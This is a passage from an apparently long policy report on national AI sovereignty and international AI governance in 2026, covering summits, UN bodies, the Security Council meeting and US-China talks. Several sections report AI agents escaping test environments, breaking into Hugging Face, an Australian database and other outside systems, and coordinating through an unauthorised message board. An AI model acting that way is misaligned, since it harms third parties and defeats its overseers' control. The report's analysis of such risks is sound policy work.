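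Allies mostly saw the cutoff as a lesson about their dependence on American technology. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, called it "another wake-up call". Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, compares it with the Snowden leaks of 2013 on American surveillance. After those leaks, President Obama reassured Americans that one surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens. This alarmed people in other countries, and Europeans began looking for alternatives to American services. Kerry thinks the order similarly treated allies as adversaries. R Street, another American think tank, says the order signalled that the government was ready to cut off access at any time and need not disclose why. The former Trump adviser Dean Ball found it absurd that the administration favoured selling advanced chips to China but would not let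 Britain use the best American models.

At the G7 summit in June, during the hold, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" preferential access to the newest models. CEPA warns that this would make access a privilege. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries will receive stronger or weaker versions of the same model.

It is too early to say how much allied policy has changed. Most of these reactions date from the weeks after the order, and several come from American critics of the administration. Kerry's 135 projects cannot all be a response to the order, because India and the Gulf states began theirs earlier. The European Union, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica while the order was still in force. They seem to want both American technology and some protection against losing it.

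### A planning model of sovereignty and openness

A country has to decide how much of that protection to buy and how much to keep relying on foreign partners. Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consulting firm Accenture, treat this as an optimisation problem in which a government divides a fixed budget among four areas and chooses how open to be.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D, C, M, N | National capacity in data, computing, models and norms (how well AI fits local languages and values), each from 0 to 1 |
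| S | Sovereignty index, a weighted average of the four capacities |
| O | Openness to foreign technology and research, from 0 (isolated) to 1 (fully connected) |
| α | Weight the government gives to sovereignty, from 0 to 1 |
| g and k | Size of the benefits of openness, and how quickly they level off |
| p and λ | Exposure to foreign pressure per unit of openness, and how much the government minds it |

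Spending on capacity has diminishing returns. Spending x on computing, for instance, gives C = 1 − e^(−ax), where a is higher for countries that spend more effectively. If the first billion raises C from 0 to 0.63, the second adds only 0.23. Control over models also depends on having data and computing together, because chips and suitable data are each largely wasted without the other. Singh and Sengupta therefore add a term θDC to M, up to a maximum of 1. With θ = 0.5, a country with D = 0.8 and C = 0.1 gains only 0.04 from this term, while one with 0.45 in each gains about 0.10.

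The government then maximises

W = αS + (1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λpO.

The first term is the value of sovereignty, and the second is the benefit of openness, such as access to better tools and foreign talent. The third is the harm from exposure.

Two rules follow. The government should spend on each area until the next rupee adds the same amount to the sovereignty index in all four. It should also increase openness until the benefit of a little more equals the added exposure. Setting the two equal gives

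O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k,

or 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range.

Suppose α = 0.6, g = 1, k = 4, p = 0.5 and λ = 1. Then O* = 0.4/0.5 − 0.25 = 0.55, so the country should be a little more than half open. If its main supplier then cuts it off for 18 days and the government becomes twice as concerned about exposure, λ rises to 2 and O* falls to 0.4/1 − 0.25 = 0.15. A short interruption can therefore justify a large reduction in openness, even if the foreign technology is as good as before.

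Singh and Sengupta conclude that the best choice is usually a middle course between complete isolation and complete openness, which they call managed interdependence. But the formula supports a middle course only for some parameter values. In the example, the country should isolate itself if λ is 3.2 or more and open fully if λ is 0.64 or less. Singh and Sengupta do not estimate these parameters for any country, so their conclusion depends more on judgement than on the mathematics.

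The paper calculates a minimum return for Indian projects. By older estimates, each rupee the Indian government raises costs society between 1.54 and 2.17 rupees. Dividing this by α = 0.7 gives a minimum return of 2.2 to 3.1. But the sovereignty index isn't measured in money, so officials couldn't apply this threshold until someone decided how many rupees a gain of 0.01 in the index is worth.

The model also treats spending and openness as separate choices, but building domestic capacity could make openness safer, because a hospital system with a domestic model in reserve is less vulnerable to a cutoff. Singh and Sengupta recognise this when they advise India to keep buying foreign tools but to run sensitive public services on machines in the country, put exit clauses in contracts and maintain domestic fallbacks. The episode in June suggests that fallbacks matter most, since an exit clause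 helps a customer leave a supplier in an orderly way but does not keep a service running when the supplier suddenly becomes unavailable.

The model's largest omission for studying coordination on risk is other countries. It leaves out the danger that one country's AI poses to others and how rivals respond to that country's spending. A policy that is best for each country in this model could still leave all of them worse off.

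### Sovereignty as a product

In the planning model, a government that buys a foreign company's chips and installs them at home raises its computing capacity and therefore its sovereignty index. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) questions whether such purchases bring much control. The paper examines how Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, used the word "sovereign" on its corporate blog from 2019 to 2025, along with the sales material of cloud and model companies. Nvidia tells governments that every country needs sovereign AI and works with more than ten of them on it. In India, it has trained over 100,000 developers and supplies a Hindi model to companies. A country may own the building and the machines but depend on one foreign firm for the chips, much of the software and the skills of its engineers.

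Amazon and Microsoft offer "sovereign" clouds that keep European customers' data in Europe. But both companies are American, so American law can still require them to hand over that data. They can also cut off a customer's service. France's digital minister has called such offers "sovereignty-washing".

Yew and colleagues compare this with oil in the Middle East. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, a forerunner of BP, used complicated royalty formulas to calculate what it owed Iran. Iran and the company could argue about the formulas, but the larger question of who controlled the oil was not up for negotiation. Even after new contracts in the 1970s gave producing countries formal ownership, governments that could not scrutinise a company's operations had little real authority over it. For AI, Yew and colleagues recommend measuring the amount of technology that suppliers actually transfer and tracing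 what happens to a country's data.

The study acknowledges that its comparison between AI companies and oil companies is imperfect. Oil companies needed access to a resource that existed only in certain places, whereas AI companies sell a product they can install almost anywhere. Buyers of AI may therefore have less to bargain with than oil states had, although they can supply land, electricity and data. The study also relies heavily on what companies say in public, which is good evidence of how they sell sovereignty but not of how much control each buyer ends up with. Abu Dhabi's contract with Microsoft, for instance, may protect the buyer better than a standard offer would.

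### More parties, but better-informed ones

National AI programmes could make an agreement on risk harder to reach by increasing the number of governments that have to accept it. Suppose that each government able to train advanced AI has an independent 90% chance of accepting a limit. The chance that all of them accept is 81% with two governments and 35% with ten. The parties would also have more sites to inspect, and each would have more rivals to worry about.

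Clancy and Naugle describe how the worry could reinforce itself. A government sees a rival's AI growing, puts more electricity, water and skilled people into its own, and gives the rival reason to do the same. Eventually, one of them may find it cheaper to damage the other's data centres than to build more, and Clancy and Naugle cite Iranian drone attacks on data centres as an early case. Their model is a causal diagram without numbers, and it assumes that AI becomes an instrument of national power. It shows how an arms race could develop but not how likely one is.

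However, most of the 135 projects probably don't add to the list of countries that an agreement on the most dangerous systems would need. Singh and Sengupta advise India to adapt existing models for health, farming and welfare instead of trying to train a leading one. If India takes this advice, an agreement on the largest training runs would hardly need its consent. The few governments that control the chip supply could also use other countries' dependence on it to enforce a limit. They would lose that power if enough countries responded to cutoffs by making their own chips, as China is trying to do.

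A government's ability to test models has clearer benefits. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Fable's safeguards before its release, as did the American government and private groups. Its staff therefore had some first-hand knowledge when the American government and Anthropic disagreed about how weak the safeguards were. Most other governments had to rely on what others told them. A state that can check such claims is more useful in an agreement because it can tell the other parties whether a developer has met a safety standard.

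Testing also costs much less than training a leading model and does not create another competitor. A government could hire a hundred specialists and rent computing power for them without building anything a rival would fear. Some of what governments now pay for in the name of sovereignty, such as skilled staff and secure computers, would be useful for testing, but a national copy of last year's best model would add little.

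But testers need access to models, and Britain did not get it in June despite its expertise, when the order applied to all foreign nationals. Kerry recommends that the United States review new models together with the G7 and the international network of safety institutes. That would give allies a reason to invest in testing, but Washington would have to share a process it now keeps confidential. CEPA expects Chinese systems to match Fable within months, many with fewer safeguards, and American export controls cannot cover them. When a Chinese developer publishes its model's weights, any institute with enough computing power can download and test the model without permission from either government.

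## The record of worldwide talks on AI

Governments that want control over their own AI have kept discussing it with one another. Since 2023 they have met mainly at the UN and at a series of summits, each with a different host. Participation has grown in both settings, and the UN has created two new bodies. But no worldwide agreement requires a government to limit its most advanced systems, and recent summit texts omit the first one's warning of catastrophe.

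### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain chose the guests, so the summit was a small-group arrangement, but the group included both the United States and China. Russia took no part. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories wrote that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern. They also wrote of "enormous global opportunities", and Natorski finds this pairing of danger and benefit throughout international texts on AI. The signatories promised little beyond research and further meetings, though the summit led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

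At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers were more precise. They said that "severe risks" could come from a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union (EU) endorsed this statement, and the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a shorter declaration. China attended the summit but signed neither document.

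Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made a separate voluntary promise in Seoul. Each would set risk thresholds for its models, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. No government accepted a commitment as demanding at any of the four summits, but the companies chose their own thresholds and could change them later.

The focus of the talks moved away from safety at the Paris summit in February 2025. Nawar's *Global AI governance at a crossroads* reports that 58 countries, including France, China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety, but the only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the threat to "information integrity" from false or manipulated content. The United States and Britain did not sign. Nawar writes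 that both thought the text lacked "operational clarity" and was weak on national security. Their motives probably differed, because the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech, while Britain complained that the statement did too little on the harder security questions.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States was again among the countries endorsing the declaration. Nawar counts 86 in all, including China. The summit's theme was "AI for All", and the declaration deals mainly with access to the technology, digital infrastructure and economic development. It presents security as a way to help people trust and adopt AI, and leaves safety measures voluntary. Shortly before the declaration came out, Michael Kratsios of the White House told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally'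 rejects global AI governance* (2026).

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Notable absentees | What it says on the worst risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | "Severe risks", including evasion of human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries | United States, Britain | Risks to "information integrity" |
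| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries | None of the leading AI powers | No warning of catastrophe |

Nawar thinks American policy was consistent throughout. In his view, the United States rejected the Paris statement because it allowed for later supranational constraints, and accepted the New Delhi declaration because it did not. This is plausible, but both texts were voluntary, so legal force cannot explain the difference. The administration had commercial reasons to be in New Delhi, where it was offering other governments help to buy American AI. It also disliked much of the language about sustainability and inclusion that France had put at the centre of its summit.

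Over the four summits, the number of countries endorsing the text tripled, and the warnings about severe risk disappeared. Between Seoul and Paris the group doubled in size, which may have made a vaguer text necessary, but a new host with different priorities also took over the drafting, and the United States changed its president. Four summits are too few to separate these causes. The evidence that AI agents can escape their developers' control became much stronger after Seoul, so the change does not reflect better news about the technology.

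Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN began later. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, proposed by the United States. In July it adopted a second, proposed by China, on helping poorer countries develop AI skills. Both passed without a vote and are nonbinding. In September 2024 all 193 members adopted the Global Digital Compact, also nonbinding, in which they committed to closer cooperation on AI. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the idea of a scientific panel came partly from a group of advisers whom Secretary-General António Guterres had appointed in 2023.

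In August 2025 the Assembly adopted a single resolution, again without a vote, that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss it.

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity | All member states, with companies, researchers and campaign groups |
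| Term | Three years for each member | Two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 |
| What it produces | An annual report and shorter briefs | A summary by the two co-chairs |
| Limits on its powers | No policy recommendations, and no work on military AI | No power to make binding decisions |

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 members cast no vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution that created the panel pass without a vote. The recorded split therefore appeared because the United States had changed its position, which is the pattern Voeten described.

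The rule against recommendations follows the practice of the UN's climate panel. The Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the preliminary report of July 2026 recommends no policies. Governments with opposite policies can therefore accept the same evidence. For example, the AI panel can report that no reliable method exists for controlling highly autonomous systems, and let governments decide whether to respond with a licence, a treaty or more research. The disadvantage is that the next step falls to the Global Dialogue, which cannot take decisions.

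Some critics doubt that the panel is independent. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points to another article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, which argues that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence. The appointment process gives grounds for concern, because the Secretary-General proposed the members and governments approved them. The rules provide some protection, since no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.

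The panel's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its rules are. In September 2026 it published a brief on how AI agents built by OpenAI, an American developer, had escaped from a test and attacked another company. A panel anxious to please the leading companies or the American government could easily have justified waiting for its next annual report. The brief is weaker evidence of whether the panel would be as direct about a Chinese developer, a question that has not come up in the same way.

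The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Stokel-Walker, it drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, so about 30 member states sent no delegation. Guterres announced four voluntary measures there: a child safety pledge, a fund for AI, a network to help countries build AI skills and an initiative on AI's environmental effects.

The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the protection of children as one of the summary's recurring themes. France, Spain and the UN children's agency had already formed a coalition on the subject. Governments can agree to protect children without giving up any advantage over their rivals, so agreement on this is weak evidence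 that they could agree to limit training runs.

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on the most important areas for international governance, which is more than a summary but much less than a negotiation. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the first chance to strengthen their mandates will be a review in 2027 or 2028. Until then, governments can propose new resolutions in the General Assembly, as the United States and China both did in 2024.

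### The incidents before the Security Council meeting

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, as Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) notes. South Korea organised another in September 2025. There, nine months after convening its own meeting, the United States spoke against global governance of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* calls this a sharper break than the refusal to sign in Paris, when American officials had not yet explicitly rejected the idea.

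The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the dangers of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France used its presidency that month to put the subject on the agenda.

Several incidents had made the danger less hypothetical. In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped their closed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers to download. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack and counted about 17,600 actions over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). According to the scientific panel's brief, the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Anthropic reported four cases in which its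 models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database in June. Australia had learned of it only months later. This is a clear example of a risk that crosses borders, because nobody had set out to attack Australia and its government had no part in deciding how the company tested its agents.

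Meanwhile, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing development until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they supported the idea, though Stokel-Walker notes that they did not help fill in the details.

Bengio, who is also co-chair of the UN panel, answered the executives in the Council. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." He argued that the race among the companies results from their own choices. He is right in the sense that no law prevents a company from training its next model later. But a company that slows down alone may let a competitor take the lead, which is why the executives went to governments. Their appeal would be more convincing if they had also published the conditions on which they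 would accept a slowdown.

### What the speakers asked for

The executives' proposals to the Council were more specific than anything in the four summit declarations. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted a way for states to assess the most advanced models and verify one another's commitments. Finally, he asked for common standards for testing models and a system for notifying governments of serious incidents.

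Altman also asked for common standards, and for secure channels that governments and operators of critical services such as power grids could use to warn each other of newly found weaknesses. He said companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that they can control them. Bengio called for a shared definition of an AI incident, since one country might otherwise report as an incident what another considers a routine test result. He also called for licensing the most advanced AI, a proposal he could make only in his own name because the panel he co-chairs may not recommend policies.

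Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagreed in part. He wanted companies to publish full records of what their agents had done, but he warned against frightening stories about AI. He thought the greatest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. His company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). Keeping the strongest models closed would have left Hugging Face worse off that week, though open models would also be available to attackers.

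Governments then divided over who should make the rules. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes him as adding that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The American position allows governments to talk but excludes any talks that might end in a worldwide rule. It leaves open what the United States might agree with China alone.

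China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite view, warning against the use of AI for "digital hegemony" and calling the technology "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also asked for more cooperation on open-source AI and for public oversight of technology companies. These positions suit China because it is in second place, its developers publish many of their models, and its main rival would have more to lose from shared rules. But China already regulates its own companies' algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content, so the positions are more than rhetoric. Fu's remarks do not establish whether China would let foreigners inspect its data centres, which is the most important question for an agreement.

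France wanted rules within the UN. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said AI must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control its risks, and urged governments to set up a global mechanism. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control, but said each state should set its own domestic controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and work by consensus. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, gives both positions. Requiring consensus would let any participating state block a decision, as Russia did in the talks on autonomous weapons.

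Barrot compared AI with nuclear technology, whose dangers had also led governments to create international controls. The comparison gives his case only limited support. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, when three countries already had nuclear weapons, and no international body can yet enforce a limit on those weapons. France's own position is mixed. President Macron told the Assembly that countries must be able to audit the models they use, but also that France intends to take part in the race to develop the most advanced ones. On 9 November the Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories affirm a "common responsibility" for making advanced AI safe. Its tone is closer to that of the Bletchley summit than to that of the 2025 Paris summit.

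Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that Britain would make AI central to its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and would seek a single set of global safety standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). He has little recent G20 agreement on AI to build on. During South Africa's presidency in 2025, members could not agree on a ministerial declaration about AI, so the hosts issued a chair's statement, which a host publishes when members will not endorse a common text (Gillwald, 2026, *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance*).

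The meeting was a briefing, at which Council members hear experts and state their views but need not adopt anything. Six days later, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the voluntary White House accord on outside audits. The companies had asked governments for common international standards, but the accord is national and has no legal force.

### More attention, few obligations

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Starting from 2022 exaggerates the increase a little, because that year's debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few heads of government had any reason to mention AI. Speeches can also mention AI for different reasons, such as to ask for data centres, warn of killer robots or advertise a national strategy.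 Even so, it is hard to find another subject that became so prominent in the debate so quickly.

The record differs across the three meanings of decline. Participation has grown, from 28 countries at Bletchley Park to 163 in Geneva. Output has grown in quantity, with new resolutions, declarations, reports and pledges every year, but the summit texts have become weaker on severe risk. Willingness to accept binding rules is low in the United States and Russia. It is unknown for most other governments, because no one has offered them a binding worldwide text. The closest thing to one is a binding regional treaty on AI that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened for signature in 2024. States outside Europe may join. The treaty concerns human rights and democracy much more than the control of dangerous systems, and it lets governments exempt national security.

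"Decline" describes this record only in part. There was no worldwide law on advanced AI in 2023 to decline from, but American support for cooperation did fall. In 2024 the United States proposed the UN's first resolution on AI and convened the Security Council to discuss the technology, and in 2026 it voted against the appointment of a panel of scientists. The new bodies offer some support for the view that cooperation is changing form, though so far they constrain no one. Natorski argues that this is because states have kept the final say over AI at every stage, from setting the agenda to carrying out what they agree, and have used it to produce soft law, meaning commitments that no court can enforce. He cites a survey that found 47 proposals for new international AI institutions, several modelled on the atomic energy agency. Governments have chosen to create the kinds that study and discuss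 AI.

### The argument over a UN-centred framework

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) makes the fullest recent case for putting the UN at the centre of AI governance. It argues that data, models and their effects cross borders too easily for any one country's regulation to contain them, and that existing international efforts are scattered and sometimes at odds. As evidence, it cites a rise in AI incidents worldwide from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from a database of news reports, so some of the rise reflects greater press interest in AI. The report appeared under the auspices of the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies, and its conclusion matches the Chinese government's policy. However, the argument about borders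 does not depend on who makes it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge.

A second argument concerns fairness, since the UN is the only forum where all countries take part on formally equal terms. Gillwald writes that many countries in the global South feel no nostalgia for the old order, whose rules, in her view, largely failed to serve most of the world. Their governments might see a deal among a few powerful states as a continuation of that order and decline to enforce it. That would matter most for risks that many states have to police together.

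The Australian case provides a more practical reason. In the same week as the Council meeting, the United States and China were discussing a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but it would not have helped Australia. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that countries should handle what they can at national level and that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting and reporting incidents. If 190 countries each had to build their own system, most would have none. A shared system would require little of the powerful states, and agreements of that kind did best for other technologies.

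The UN, however, cannot compel the states that matter. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, says that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. One of those governments rejects worldwide rules outright. Oweke helped to build the UN's new bodies, but he thinks that persuading Washington to give them a larger role will be "an extremely uphill task". He also complains that technology companies call for international action but have not taken a meaningful part in the UN's discussions of it. That complaint is a little severe, given that staff of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined a commission at the International Telecommunication Union in the summer of 2026, but the commission deals mostly with trust, access and practical uses of AI.

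The UN is also slow. The Dialogue meets for two days a year, and the leading developers will have released several generations of models between its first and second sessions. Some governments want faster development because they expect to gain from it, while others want protection from the consequences, so a text that satisfies all of them is likely to be weak. The Center on International Cooperation, which supports the process, concedes that the UN's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement harder.

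The strength of these objections depends on what the UN is expected to do. It is unlikely to limit American and Chinese training runs, and a better-designed forum would not change that. The Security Council can legally bind every member state, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto its decisions. The objections are much weaker against a shared incident register or a common body of evidence. Neither needs American consent to begin, although a register without reports from American companies would miss most of the serious cases.

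Despite the veto, the Council can still make binding decisions that all five permanent members want. In 2004 it required every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. None of the five had to give up anything, and the resolution passed unanimously. The Council could adopt Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons in the same way. Writing the national laws would be difficult, because to have any effect the ban would have to cover models that anyone can download. China asked the Council for more cooperation on those models.

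## Smaller groups and the agreement between the United States and China

While the worldwide talks produced reports and summaries, governments also worked on AI in smaller groups. In the summer of 2026 the United States and China each gathered about thirty partners around its own initiative, and in September they agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. If cooperation is changing form, these arrangements should begin to constrain states as the older bodies weaken, but so far governments have mostly used them to promise trade, access to technology and talks.

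### What the groups offer their members

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative, in December 2025. According to Tanner and colleagues, ten partners joined in June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, endorsed the initiative's principles in a separate statement.

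Members of Pax Silica accept no binding duties, but the department is offering some funding. On 1 July it invited bids for three grants of $1 million to $50 million each, or $150 million at most in total. The grants are for a platform that records where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. Such records could one day help to verify a limit on AI, because inspectors would need to know which data centres had received the chips. But the platform is designed to speed up trade, and a company that wanted to hide shipments could send them by another route.

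At the same June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a broader text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. It commits them to a "pro-growth approach" to AI, in keeping with the American doctrine of "innovation sovereignty".

China's equivalent is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Asia Times (2026) reports 28 new AI partners for China, mainly from the global South, which matches if China is the twenty-ninth signatory. The organization is the only one of these groups on the way to becoming a formal intergovernmental organization, with a founding agreement and a planned headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese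 officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. A separate Chinese action plan, released at the same conference, covers eight areas of AI cooperation, one of which is security.

Both powers are offering help with building AI skills and infrastructure, which is what most governments want. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's Geneva dialogue. Only governments ranked this help first, while most of the other groups put safety first. A great power that wants to attract thirty partners quickly therefore has little reason to begin with limits on dangerous systems.

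The G7 has run the Hiroshima AI Process since 2023. It consists of voluntary principles for developers of the most advanced AI systems and a framework for companies to report how they manage risks. Officials updated the framework in May 2026. A month later at Évian, the G7 leaders discussed how to share information about AI incidents but did not mention the process in their declarations. Their firmest commitments on AI concerned children, including joint measures against AI-generated images of sexual abuse.

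Of the smaller groups, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science deals most directly with severe risk and is the least political. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, set it up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are government bodies that test models and compare methods. In July 2026, Britain's institute reported 19 cases, over ten test runs, in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and finds that almost no evaluation body in its sample has the power to act on what it discovers.

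The network's American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with five leading developers, but the president's June order gave the lead on new models to the Treasury and the security agencies. Tanner and colleagues consider it unclear whether the two efforts will connect. If they don't, the center could know less about the newest models than officials outside the network.

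| Arrangement | Members | Main commitments | Money | Provision on severe AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths; nonbinding | Up to $150 million in grants | None known |
| AI Opportunity statement | United States and 34 others | A pro-growth approach to AI | None known | None known |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, led by China | To found the organisation and cooperate on innovation | No known budget | None known |
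| G7 at Évian | Seven countries and the EU, with five guest countries | Nine declarations, including one on child safety | None known for AI safety | Discussion of incident sharing |
| Safety institute network | Ten founding members, without China | To develop and compare ways of testing models | National budgets | Tests for dangerous behaviour, with no power to block a release |

None of these groups includes both the United States and China, which own most of the computing power. An arrangement between those two countries would have to cover whatever the groups leave out.

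### Two governments' texts of one agreement

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) had thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst dangers. During the visit, President Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

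Afterwards each government published its own list of results. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, quotes the two passages together, and they are close to identical:

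| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". China's English text still calls it AI. The difference in names hardly matters for safety, but it shows a weakness of separate statements. If the governments later disagree about a more important word, such as "incident", they will have no joint text to settle the question. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the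 White House did not define that word.

The two sides held their first dialogue on AI a few days before the visit, during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At those talks, the American side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

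Placing AI within the trade talks helps because these officials already meet often and have their leaders' attention. But it also ties AI safety to the rest of the relationship. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September the leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months. If the truce collapses, either government may cancel the next meeting on AI along with everything else on the agenda.

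The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Wang Zichen, a Chinese analyst at a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that such working-level contacts could make stability less dependent on the two presidents. His point also applies to AI, because an AI incident may need an answer within hours, and technical staff who know each other could probably respond sooner than two leaders could.

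### What a channel for incidents can do

Suppose an American company's agent escapes during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and gets into the computers that run a Chinese port. Engineers there see an intrusion from American servers and cannot tell whether it is an accident or the start of an attack. Through the channel, the American government could tell China that an agent has escaped, list the servers it is using and explain how to block it. The warning would help the port limit the damage and might persuade the Chinese government not to retaliate.

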